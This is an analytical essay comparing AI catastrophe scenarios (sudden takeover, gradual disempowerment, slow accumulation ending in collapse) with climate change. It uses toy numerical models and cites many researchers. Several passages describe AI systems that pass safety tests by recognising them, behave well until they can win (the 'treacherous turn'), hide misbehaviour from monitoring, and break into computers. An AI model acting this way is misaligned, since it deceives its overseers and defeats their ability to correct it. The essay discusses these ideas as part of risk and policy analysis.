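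Go is a favourable example because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself as often as needed, which isn't possible with governing a country. But AI research may be easier to speed up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that in only four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI, each improvement could bring the next one sooner.

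Bostrom also explained why such systems might behave well until they could win. An AI system with goals its developers do not share is safest if it cooperates while it is weak, because they would correct or delete it if it misbehaved. Once they can no longer stop it, it has no further reason to cooperate. Bostrom called the resulting change in behavior a "treacherous turn".

Carlsmith reasons in much the same way. A system with long-term goals usually gains influence when people start using it, so it has an incentive to pass their safety tests whatever those goals are. To behave well only during tests, it would have to recognise them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which examines premises closely related to Carlsmith's, says a system must first be able to tell whether it is in training or in use. Systems with only short-term goals would have less reason to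 wait, but companies will probably want AI to do long-term work, such as running factories.

Carlsmith also concludes that as AI systems get better at predicting the consequences of their actions, they should make fewer of the mistakes that would lead people to correct them, unless people also get better at detecting bad behaviour. Visible misbehaviour could therefore become rarer as the danger grew, whereas heat waves become more common as the climate warms.

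The next step in the argument, coordination, is one of the weaker ones. A takeover within days would require either one system to control a great many computers or many systems to act together. Copies of the same model would presumably have the same goals and might all recognise the same opportunity, but systems with different goals might compete or even expose one another, which would slow the takeover or give people a warning.

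Finally, people would get no later chance to correct the mistake. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Bostrom's argument that humanity could quickly become extinct because people consist of useful resources, such as "conveniently located atoms", and depend on many others that an AI system might want. But a takeover could be permanent even if everyone survived. Carlsmith contrasts it with the passive damage from a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but AI systems that wanted power would actively work to defeat every attempt to stop them.

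Of the five properties of pace, the argument therefore depends most on warning and reversibility, and less on how long the preparations take.

### Applying climate policy to a takeover

Much of climate policy works because damage shows up early and grows. Suppose that two technologies each cause 100 units of damage by year ten. With the first, the damage grows with the square of time:

total damage by year *t* = *t*²

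With the second, nothing happens until year ten, when all the damage comes at once.

| Year | Damage so far, growing harm | Damage so far, sudden harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 9 | 81 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |

In year five, people can see a quarter of the year-ten damage from the first technology and none from the second. Suppose a government starts work on a law when the damage reaches 10 units, and the law takes two years to pass and then stops all further damage. With growing harm, the work starts after about 3.2 years and the law takes effect after about 5.2, when the damage is 27 units, so it prevents the other 73. With sudden harm, the work starts in year ten and the law prevents none of the damage.

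A faster government would do better only against the growing harm. If it could pass the law in two months, it would prevent 89 units of that harm but none of the sudden harm, because it would still have made the mistake of waiting for damage.

Quiet years can also mislead people about the risk. Suppose a government is sure that AI will either do no harm or cause a disaster in year ten, and puts the chance of disaster at 10%. After five quiet years the chance is still 10%, because those years would be quiet in either case. If the government instead spreads the 10% evenly over the decade, five quiet years reduce the chance to about 5% (0.05 / 0.95). But AI systems can take over only once they are capable enough, so most of the chance belongs in the later years, and a quiet start should reduce it only slightly.

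Adaptation would fail against a takeover because AI systems trying to take control would look for gaps in whatever defenses people built. A sea wall works partly because the sea doesn't do this. After a takeover, the AI systems could also prevent people from building new defenses. Some adaptation to lesser harms would still help, since computers that are harder to break into protect against ordinary criminals as well as AI systems.

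Distant targets suit climate policy because every tonne of carbon dioxide that people don't emit reduces the warming a little. A country that aims for net-zero emissions by 2050 and gets there in 2055 has still done most of the good, but a rule meant to prevent a takeover in 2030 does no good if it arrives in 2031. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* advises against panic on the grounds that people will be dealing with AI's dangers for years to come, however urgent they seem. That advice is sound for most of the dangers, but a takeover could end people's efforts early.

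Scientific assessments have a similar problem. A panel on the IPCC's schedule might not report until after a takeover. The more frequent reports that Chatonsky wants would be little help if they counted only past harm, because none would show a takeover until it had happened. Even a useful report would have to pass through slow institutions, which Amodei compares to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

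Governments signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992 largely because of forecasts, and people who worry about AI could also use forecasts to argue for policy. But climate scientists could compare their forecasts with the warming that followed, and they gained credibility when they were right. Someone who forecasts a single takeover has no smaller takeovers to check the forecast against.

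In one respect, a sudden harm may be easier to prevent. Carlsmith compares companies that release unsafe AI with companies that emit carbon dioxide, because in both cases other people bear most of the harm. But he notes that emitters usually suffer little, and only after a delay, while a sufficiently large AI failure could hurt the people who caused it, perhaps immediately. An executive who expects to die in a takeover has a selfish reason to be careful that an oil executive mostly lacks. However, each release might add only a little risk, so many executives could each accept a risk that seems small, even as the total grows large.

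### The warnings of autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers or got around their security. In September, Amodei warned that, without more work on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents could become able to seize control of the internet in six to twelve months (Veiga 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Associated Press). That would be between March and September 2027.

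Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that Amodei had in mind a more capable version of the swarm that attacked the company Hugging Face. Amodei published a three-part plan for slowing the industry down and committed Anthropic to the first part whatever its competitors did. He was describing what AI might become able to do, not predicting that it would happen, and people might eventually recover from losing the internet. But the timetable of climate policy is too slow for a threat that comes with only months of warning.

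A few days before Amodei's warning, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. He put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put it above 10%.

In October, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a much higher figure in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He thinks there is about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone, and that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He does not claim the number is precise. He chose it because several of the most basic disputes about AI are unresolved, and he expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants to pause AI development now.

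The number is the least convincing part of Irving's case, since someone just as unsure could have said 10%. His point about timing holds at either figure. Waiting for better evidence helps only if it arrives while people can still use it. Climate scientists have settled many disputes while the world warmed, and although the wait did some harm, people can still cut emissions. Irving may be too pessimistic about AI, though, because researchers don't need a takeover to learn whether a system deceives its testers.

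In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect* in October, Philip Ball objects to the whole debate. He argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else, and that journalists accept it because they assume the people who build AI must know best. He thinks this framing is the real problem, and that arguing about probabilities misses it. He also thinks Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are dangerous because they are so brilliant.

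Ball has good reason to distrust the percentages, which are mostly personal judgements by people who share workplaces and assumptions. His criticism is weaker against the premises, which anyone can examine without trusting Coxon or Hubinger. The fear also predates the AI industry, as Veiga shows. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and less than a decade later Norbert Wiener warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own goals.

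Another critic, Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of humans who use AI to oppress, hurt and kill other humans. That danger may well be more likely than a takeover, but claim 4 is about which risk is gravest. Deliberate misuse could also be sudden, for example if someone used AI to design and release a deadly virus.

### Whether AI is reliable enough to take over

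Gus Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, gives a more specific reason to doubt a sudden takeover. He considers scenarios in which AI systems make themselves indispensable to officials, run a criminal enterprise undetected for months, behave well for a long time and then turn on people, or compromise every computer on Earth at once. All of these require AI to be very reliable, and he thinks its reliability is improving much more slowly than its capabilities.

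A model that succeeds at a task 80% of the time has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but only a 41% chance of succeeding in all four (0.8⁴). In a test on real tax work that Skorburg cites, the best models got 78% of single attempts right but got five in a row right only 29% of the time. He also cites a study of more than a hundred people who build AI agents. It found that 68% of the agents in use that the researchers could measure took no more than ten steps before a human intervened, because their designers did not trust them to go further.

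This is good evidence that most agents in ordinary use could not carry out a long plan unaided. Skorburg acknowledges that it will not stay true forever, and the way reliability works means that the change could be abrupt. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and fails if any of them fails:

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing the plan |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

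Raising each step's chance of success by less than five percentage points turns a plan that would almost certainly fail into one that usually works. AI systems also might not need every attempt to succeed. If they could fail unnoticed, the relevant figure would be closer to 99.8% than to 41%.

However, the same improvement would show up in ordinary work. Companies would notice if their agents began to finish 100-step projects, so people should get some warning that AI had become reliable enough for a takeover. They would not learn from this whether any system intended one.

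Skorburg thinks slower harm is more likely. He worries most that people will hand over work and decisions to AI in ways they cannot easily reverse, because making AI reliable usually means rebuilding human work around it.

### How researchers divide the risk

No recent survey seems to have asked researchers to split the probability of catastrophe between a sudden takeover and a slow loss of control. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares used as a model for their own, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, but the question did not separate the two routes.

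*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a ranking of 24 kinds of risk, for which 272 experts each chose the three that concerned them most over 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Most of the categories could include both sudden and slow harm, so the ranking provides little evidence about claim 4.

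An older survey also covered speed, but only the speed of AI progress. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) presents answers that Vincent Müller and Bostrom collected in 2012 and 2013. Respondents assumed that AI had reached human level and estimated how soon it would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimates were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Among respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, they were 5% and 50%. The answers predate nearly all of today's AI, so they are mainly useful as a record of how unusual it once was to expect a fast takeoff.

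Researchers still disagree about whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), some expect improvements to be continuous and observable, and AI could reach human level soon without then making a sudden jump. Yampolskiy says a common objection to worrying about AI is that a soft takeoff will leave time to prepare. He replies that nobody knows how fast takeoff will be, so it is prudent to be ready for the worst case. That supports preparing for a sudden takeover, but it does not show that one is likely. A sudden takeover could also follow a soft takeoff, since AI systems could improve steadily for years and still choose to act within a single week.

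### Whether smaller incidents give warning

The incidents of summer 2026 are probably the best reason to doubt that a takeover would come without warning. AI models did things nobody had asked them to do, people found out, and within weeks the head of a leading AI company was calling for a slowdown. People saw quite a lot that summer even though the damage was small, whereas in the worked example they see nothing in year five.

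The incidents also bear on Eugene Norman's objection that the imagined danger from AI is discontinuous. If a break-in by AI agents is a small step towards a takeover, Norman is wrong about this and has less reason to dismiss the danger. But then people who fear a takeover would have to give up part of their case, because a danger with smaller steps leading up to it is more like climate change than they say.

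How much they must give up depends on whether future systems will keep making visible mistakes. The known incidents involve systems that did not hide what they were doing or did not hide it well enough. If Carlsmith is right that more capable systems will be caught less often, fewer incidents in a year could mean either that AI had become safer or that it had become better at hiding misbehavior. To find out which, researchers would have to deliberately give systems opportunities to misbehave and check whether their monitoring catches it.

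The incidents could also make AI look more dangerous than it is. Veiga reports that some observers say people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found early signs of some capabilities AI would need to escape human control, but not at levels that would make escape possible.

The steps towards a takeover may therefore build up more gradually than the damage. A company can recover from a break-in, and a hundred such break-ins might cost less than one bad hurricane. A government that waited for serious damage would see very little before a takeover, but it would have something to act on if it investigated near misses.

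## Gradual disempowerment and its likeness to climate change

Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger in which investigators might never find a near miss. Companies, governments and ordinary people would give work to AI systems because the systems did it better or more cheaply. The systems would mostly follow their instructions, but people could still end up with no real say over their economy or government.

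Gradual disempowerment sounds much more like climate change than a takeover does. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, but Kulveit and colleagues never mention climate change. How far the likeness goes depends on the mechanism they propose.

### Why institutions serve people

AI researchers usually call an AI system "aligned" if it does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole institutions. They think today's economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned, but that this depends on people's influence. Some of that influence is explicit, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Some is implicit, because institutions run on human work and thought and so have to keep people alive and willing to cooperate. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because every modern society so far has had it.

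A government that depends on income tax, for example, loses money when its workers are ill, badly educated or on strike, so it has a reason to build hospitals and schools even if its leaders care only about themselves.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He said he would not be very scared of a government of machines that still needed people, and would worry much more about a human government that could do without them.

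Kulveit and colleagues find some evidence in rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' work. Duvenaud gives the example of Saudi Arabia, where he says relatives of the princes hold comfortable make-work jobs but have very little political freedom. Norway also sells a lot of oil and has remained a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil, and it still needs its people to work.

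Rich countries also look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners. This could be simple decency, but it could also be because pensioners vote, their children work, and most workers expect to be old one day. If AI did nearly all the work, everyone would have to rely on decency alone.

### How people could lose their influence

Economists usually answer fears of permanent unemployment by saying that even if AI were better than people at everything, people could still find paid work doing what they were least bad at. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks the cost of dealing with people could cancel the benefit. Suppose a clerk's work is worth $5 an hour to a company, but checking it and waiting for it costs $8. The company would lose money even if the clerk worked for free. Duvenaud points out that adults don't hire 12-year-olds, even at a dollar an hour. He expects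 that letting a human surgeon operate will one day seem as reckless as letting a child do it.

The state would then collect taxes from AI profits instead of wages, and would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Duvenaud adds that citizens who live on a government allowance would have plenty of time for politics and a strong incentive to campaign for a larger one. Governments might see them as a source of instability and try to reduce their power.

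Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Duvenaud says that in the past, a society with sufficiently harmful customs would either adopt better ones or lose out to a society that had them. His extreme example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that he says rejected violence and sex. He thinks the pressure to abandon harmful customs has already weakened, partly because people are richer. AI systems could now produce culture themselves and pass it to one another and to the people they talk with. Ideas that AI systems readily repeat might then spread even if they were bad for people.

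Each loss would make the others harder to stop. Voters might want the state to protect human jobs, but companies that had grown rich by replacing people could spend some of their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. If they won, they could replace more people and have more to spend on the next campaign. The state would also depend more on the companies' taxes and less on the taxes of the people who wanted protection.

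### Why obedient AI might not be enough

Most research on AI alignment tries to make a system do what its developer or user intends. Kulveit and colleagues argue that succeeding at this would not prevent disempowerment, because institutions already reward some things that people do not want, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively.

Duvenaud gives the example of clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it, and its makers know what it is, but anyone who makes something longer and more educational gets fewer views. Giving every video maker an obedient AI assistant would not change these incentives, and might only help them all make better clickbait.

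In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells a longer story about companies. Software takes over managers' work, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another and sell people large amounts of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what the firms do, and even board members no longer know whether the firms serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the firms too much to shut them down. The firms eventually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

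Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks and regulators keep up for longer, but countries with loose rules attract the automated firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. The ending stays the same. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead.

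Several commenters on the post thought that the companies' AI must have been misaligned after all. They argued that an obedient AI chief executive would tell the board what was happening and help it find a way out. Critch replied that the board might already have told the AI to consult it less often, because consultation was slow and competitors had given it up. Every board would want the others to stop operating this way, but none could risk stopping first. A critic answered that an AI system that drifts away from what its owners want whenever they stop checking is plainly misaligned.

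This dispute is partly about what to call the failure, but the more important disagreement is whether good AI advice would increase cooperation faster than AI increases competition. Duvenaud calls such advice the biggest reason for hope, but says it is not at all clear which effect will be stronger. He also doubts that governments would let everyone have a fully loyal assistant, since it could help organise a protest or a coup. A government might keep the full version for itself and give citizens a restricted one.

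### Small choices and shared costs

The choices that cause global warming are mostly small and sensible, such as driving to work because the bus takes an hour longer. Similarly, a hospital might use an AI surgeon because fewer patients die, and a voter might be glad of it. Climate change resembles gradual disempowerment more closely than it resembles an AI takeover, because gradual disempowerment depends as much on the people who use AI, already more than a billion, as on the handful of companies that build the most advanced systems.

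The harm also falls on everyone, so sensible choices can add up to a bad result. Suppose each of 100 firms can gain 10 units of profit by replacing its staff. Each replacement also weakens people's influence over society, which harms the owners of all 100 firms by 0.3 units each.

| Other firms that replace their staff | Result for a firm that keeps its staff | Result for a firm that replaces them |
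|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +9.7 |
| 50 | −15 | −5.3 |
| 99 | −29.7 | −20 |

A firm is 9.7 units better off if it replaces its staff, whatever the other firms do. But if all of them replace their staff, each ends up 20 units worse off than if they had all kept them. Countries face the same problem with emissions.

An important difference from climate change is that competition could remove the people most likely to argue for limits. A country that cuts its emissions alone puts itself at a disadvantage, but it usually survives and can keep arguing for a treaty. A firm that refuses to automate may go bankrupt, which would leave only those that had chosen to automate.

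Nobody in this example wants the result. Closing one firm would do little good, because another would take its customers, just as other producers can replace the oil from a closed well. Critch observes that it can be easier to persuade a whole group to skip the restaurant than to persuade one member. He therefore recommends easing the competitive pressure on everyone, as well as making each AI system safer. Even when nobody intends a harm, companies may still fight efforts to prevent it. Oil companies have fought climate policy, and firms that profit from automation would have just as much reason to fight limits on it.

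### Delayed harm and lock-in

Greenhouse gases do much of their damage long after people emit them. Disempowerment might also do its worst damage late, but for a different reason. Its early stages could be very pleasant. Duvenaud expects most goods and services to become much cheaper and better. For a long period, people might have little power but live in something like luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps growing. The frightening part comes later, when land or energy becomes scarce again and people have to compete with machines for it.

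Gradual disempowerment would be harder to notice than warming. Thermometers record rising temperatures even in years with little climate damage, whereas the usual measures of human welfare might improve for years as people lost influence. In Critch's story, cheap goods even protect the firms in court, because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure human influence directly. Such measures could include how many important decisions people still make, or how much of a government's revenue comes from their work.

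Lock-in is another similarity. Once a country has built coal plants and car-dependent suburbs, replacing them takes decades, and the carbon dioxide already in the air stays there for centuries. Companies would likewise find it hard to take work back from AI. In one version of Critch's story, some people ask their governments to shut down the automated firms, but the governments cannot do so without a civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them.

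The firms, officials and AI systems that had gained influence might use it to stop people from taking it back, whereas carbon dioxide in the air cannot act to prevent its removal. In that respect, the last stage of gradual disempowerment is closer to a takeover than to global warming.

### Why slow harm might leave no room to adapt

A city that expects the sea to rise can raise taxes, hire engineers and build a wall. If the wall is too low, voters can elect a council that promises a higher one. Warming makes all this more expensive, and severe warming might weaken the city government, but rising water does not in itself take away the council's powers.

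In gradual disempowerment, the harm is that people lose the institutions through which they would otherwise respond, or at least their influence over them. This is like having a sea wall that gets lower every time the sea rises. Kulveit and colleagues note that the process could undermine society's usual means of correcting course.

A simple model with invented numbers shows what difference this makes. Suppose that human influence over institutions stands at 75% of its original level, and that AI reduces it by 4 percentage points a year. People can also win some influence back through new laws, strikes and elections. In the first case, they always win back 5 points a year. In the second, they win back 5 points only at full influence and proportionally less when they have less, so that

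points regained per year = 5 × (influence / 100).

| Year | Influence if the ability to respond stays constant | Influence if it depends on remaining influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 85% | 72% |
| 20 | 95% | 67% |
| 30 | 100% | 58% |
| 40 | 100% | 45% |
| 50 | 100% | 23% |
| 57 | 100% | 0% |

In the first case, people recover completely within 25 years. In the second, they lose 4 points in the first year and win back only 3.75. Few people would notice the net loss of a quarter of a point, but each loss reduces what they can win back the next year. The break-even point is 80%. From 85%, the same society would have recovered fully in about 28 years.

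The second process takes more than half a century, so it is as slow as many kinds of climate damage. But slowness helps people adapt only if they keep the ability to respond. Here they have to act while their influence is still above 80%, although the pace alone might suggest that they have plenty of time. Real institutions will not follow such a neat rule, and nobody knows where a real threshold would lie or whether there is one.

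One option in the Lowy Institute's question to Australians combines gradual effects with a gradual response. People who chose that view and applied it to gradual disempowerment would be right to expect gradual effects but wrong to think a gradual response is enough. The objection to the climate comparison therefore partly holds even if claim 4 is false. An audience that expects slow harm from AI might be right about the pace and still underestimate the danger, because it also expects society to cope.

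People might adapt in another sense, by learning to live comfortably without power, as pets do. Whether that was tolerable would depend on how the powerful treated them, and they could not change that treatment if it got worse.

### The example of the aristocracy

Some critics think people could lose power and still do very well. When Kulveit and colleagues posted a summary of their paper online, one reader pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, yet individual aristocrats did not necessarily become poorer, and most other people gained. The reader thought people could similarly live off land and investments, as pensioners do now, while AI systems produced most of the wealth. The reader also expected the law to protect them, as it now protects each person from the far greater combined strength of everyone else.

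A commenter on Critch's post offered numbers that help this case. Suppose that the average investor saves 99% of their income and you save 95%, because you spend a little on being human. The commenter thought that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, your share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income that people save, the loss is smaller still:

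10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

Your share of the world's wealth would shrink by about a third, but you would be nearly 7,000 times richer. On these figures, people who spend money on human purposes fall behind their competitors so slowly that it hardly matters.

Duvenaud uses the English aristocracy to warn that owning nearly everything at the start may not be enough to secure a share of later growth. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the new entrepreneurs, but they missed out on most of the new wealth. As far as he understands, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer.

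The aristocrats also had protections that people might lack in an economy run by AI. They could take jobs, marry into families with new money, and appeal to voters and judges who were human. Pensioners can rely on courts and governments that still answer to people. The calculation above assumes that property rights last while the economy grows 10,000-fold, even though the owners contribute nothing to it. Duvenaud admits that he has no conclusive argument that people would lose everything. He thinks they might well keep a small income forever, but would be very vulnerable.

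He compares them to monkeys in a forest next to a growing city. A single city government that valued the monkeys could protect the forest, but without one, each new landowner at the forest's edge would have a reason to take a little more. People already put similar pressure on one another. For example, some supporters of property taxes like that the taxes push older people out of houses larger than they need.

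The likely outcome therefore depends on whether the law stays strong after people are no longer useful. The critics are right that losing relative power need not make anyone poorer, but if people did become poorer, they would have little power to change that.

### Whether people would notice and resist

Duvenaud argues that people can see a problem clearly and still fail to cooperate, so they might not stop gradual disempowerment even though it would happen in public. His examples are the approach of the First World War and the way companies become more bureaucratic as they age. Mowshowitz argues that if countries cannot agree to pause AI development, they will find it far harder to agree not to use AI, because every firm and government department would have to comply.

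The record on climate change partly supports both sides. The first World Climate Conference took place in 1979 and governments are still arguing about emissions, so noticing the problem was not enough. But governments have reached agreements and can still reach more. A delay of several decades would do more harm in gradual disempowerment, because people would have less influence at each new conference.

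Some commenters on Critch's post were more optimistic. One pointed out that the United States, its allies and China account for a large share of the world's output and an even larger share of its computing. These powers regulate companies, and even invade small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn leaders that an uncontrolled race could kill them along with everyone else. The commenter expected leaders to respond as they have to the threat of mutual nuclear destruction, and did not think the outcome depended on the much greater altruism needed to cut emissions at the best time for the whole world.

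Another commenter had already made the same comparison elsewhere, with nuclear restraint as the hopeful model and climate mitigation as the gloomy one. The commenter thought it unrealistic that people would keep deploying dangerous AI after a series of worsening warnings, and likened this to the United States and the Soviet Union using nuclear weapons in every war where they offered a temporary advantage. None of the many nuclear near misses led to war, which the commenter took as a sign of strong pressure against the worst outcome, but restraint almost failed each time.

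The nuclear model seems to suit a takeover better than gradual disempowerment. Leaders hold back from nuclear war partly because they would probably die in it within hours. They also know exactly which act to avoid. No single act of automation would threaten a leader's life, and many would help the leader win the next election. A country might also miss the warning signs, because a slight fall in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages is much less obvious than a missile on radar. Governments would then be more likely to respond as they have to climate change, with real but late measures.

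Governments could try to draw clearer lines, for example through a treaty under which only people may command soldiers or sentence prisoners. A government that broke such a rule would do so at a definite moment, and other countries could react. But the treaty would cover only a small part of the process, and most of the economic pressure would continue.

The optimists did not persuade Critch. In the same discussion, he estimated at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. The optimistic commenter replied that reasonably obedient and honest AI would remove most of the risk in either case.

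### Years or decades

The comparison with climate change may also fail on pace if disempowerment takes only a few years. Writers about AI often call five years gradual, and, as in the loan example, a steady process can finish much sooner than people expect. Critch deliberately tells the same story at different speeds. In his fastest version, a company releases software that can negotiate deals on its own, and people use it to set up automated organisations. Within six months these organisations are building mines and factories, and early in the second year they begin to cover the planet with factories. He asks readers not to focus on how fast the technology develops, because the competitive pressure is the same in every version.

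Duvenaud describes a long, comfortable period before resources run short, which suggests a much slower process. Neither he nor Critch offers evidence that would settle the timing, which probably depends on things nobody can predict well, such as how quickly robots become cheap. At any speed, gradual disempowerment would resemble climate change in that small choices add up to shared harms. People who expect it to unfold like climate change would be too confident about adapting in any case. They would be roughly right about the pace if it took several decades, but wrong if it took five years.

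The pace may also change. Duvenaud thinks that, most likely, people will lose influence gradually until AI runs much of the military, and then someone will seize power quickly, perhaps in a coup.

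## Slow accumulation that ends in sudden collapse

Duvenaud thinks the most likely course of events is a long decline that ends in a coup, which would be gradual at first and sudden at the end. Other writers describe AI catastrophes that follow a similar pattern, in which the damage stays tolerable for years and then society breaks down quickly.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk hypothesis is the fullest account of how slow accumulation could end in sudden collapse. In her account, smaller harms weaken institutions until they stop working, whereas in gradual disempowerment institutions keep working but stop serving people.

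### How small harms could build up

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complicated whole affect one another. The process begins with a small disturbance, or perturbation, such as a bug in one AI model. It spreads because other systems depend on that model, much as the failure of one power station can overload the next. The effects then grow because further systems build on the faulty results or the disturbance loops back to where it started. Each round leaves the whole more fragile, until a modest shock is enough to change it abruptly.

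She applies this to the economy, politics and the military, which also affect one another. For example, governments might use AI to watch their citizens. The citizens resist, the governments respond with more surveillance, and democratic institutions get weaker.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a steady build-up could have an abrupt end. Suppose that every organisation that fails brings down *r* others on average, because they rely on its AI systems. As long as *r* is below 1, a single failure leads on average to a total of

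1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

failures, including the first. Suppose also that *r* starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.05 a year as organisations come to depend more on one another.

| Year | *r* | Average number of failures after one organisation fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 10 | 1.00 | No limit except the number of organisations |

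Dependence rises by the same amount every year, and the trigger is always the failure of one organisation. The average goes from 2 to 5 in the first six years, so a straight line would put it at 7 in year ten. By then, a single failure can spread through the whole economy. Someone tracking the average would see it climb steeply in years eight and nine, but those two years might have too few failures to tell a trend from bad luck.

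### A blackout in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into smart fridges and mirrors, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs. Democracies watch their citizens much as authoritarian states do, and many people censor themselves.

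Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order together. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also start to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

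Most of these harms extend existing problems, which makes the scenario easy to follow. But the hypothesis is that a modest shock would be enough once society had become fragile, and the scenario's trigger is a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. This makes it hard to tell how much of the collapse the earlier damage caused, although it clearly caused the distrust and the failure to cooperate.

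Kasirzadeh also has difficulty showing that the collapse would be permanent. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a crisis in one region can quickly become global, as Covid did. That explains how a collapse could spread worldwide, but not why people couldn't rebuild afterwards.

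She sees no inherent reason to consider her hypothesis less plausible than a decisive takeover, and she wants researchers to examine it with computer simulations. She doesn't estimate its probability, and the scenario provides no basis for doing so. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies the idea to employment and argues that less widely shared prosperity and poorer learning could polarise society and eventually lead to a catastrophic transition.

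### Greenhouse gases, warheads and banks

Kasirzadeh compares this process to the accumulation of greenhouse gases. Each emission seems minor, but together they change the climate significantly and perhaps irreversibly. Similarly, no single fake video or lost clerical job threatens civilisation. Her comparison describes how harm accumulates and does not imply any particular speed. The time axis in her diagram of the two kinds of catastrophe has no units because she considers the timing uncertain.

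She also compares the process to the build-up of nuclear weapons, where each addition slightly raises international tension and the risk of a catastrophic war. She quotes Ord's contrast between nuclear weapons and climate change but sees gradual accumulation in both.

Her comparisons to greenhouse gases and warheads explain different parts of the 2040 scenario, which combines years of continuous harm with a sudden end. Greenhouse gases do damage as they accumulate, and so do unemployment and surveillance. A stockpile of warheads does very little damage until someone launches them, and then most of the damage happens within hours. The greenhouse gas comparison alone would convey the years of harm, but listeners would expect the sudden end only if they already associated climate change with thresholds.

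Financial crises combine slow accumulation with sudden collapse. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, builds on Kasirzadeh's work and treats them as the model case. No single powerful bank causes them. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from the others. Individual failures therefore did not lead to stricter rules, and the system withstood shocks until reserves fell too low.

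Vredenburgh's example weakens the hope that a serious accident will alert governments to the dangers of AI in time. When a system withstands an accident, people may take this as evidence that it can withstand the next one, even if its reserves are shrinking. She thinks an accident could plausibly lead to a ban if the danger is a decisive takeover, but is less likely to lead to one for some accumulating risks.

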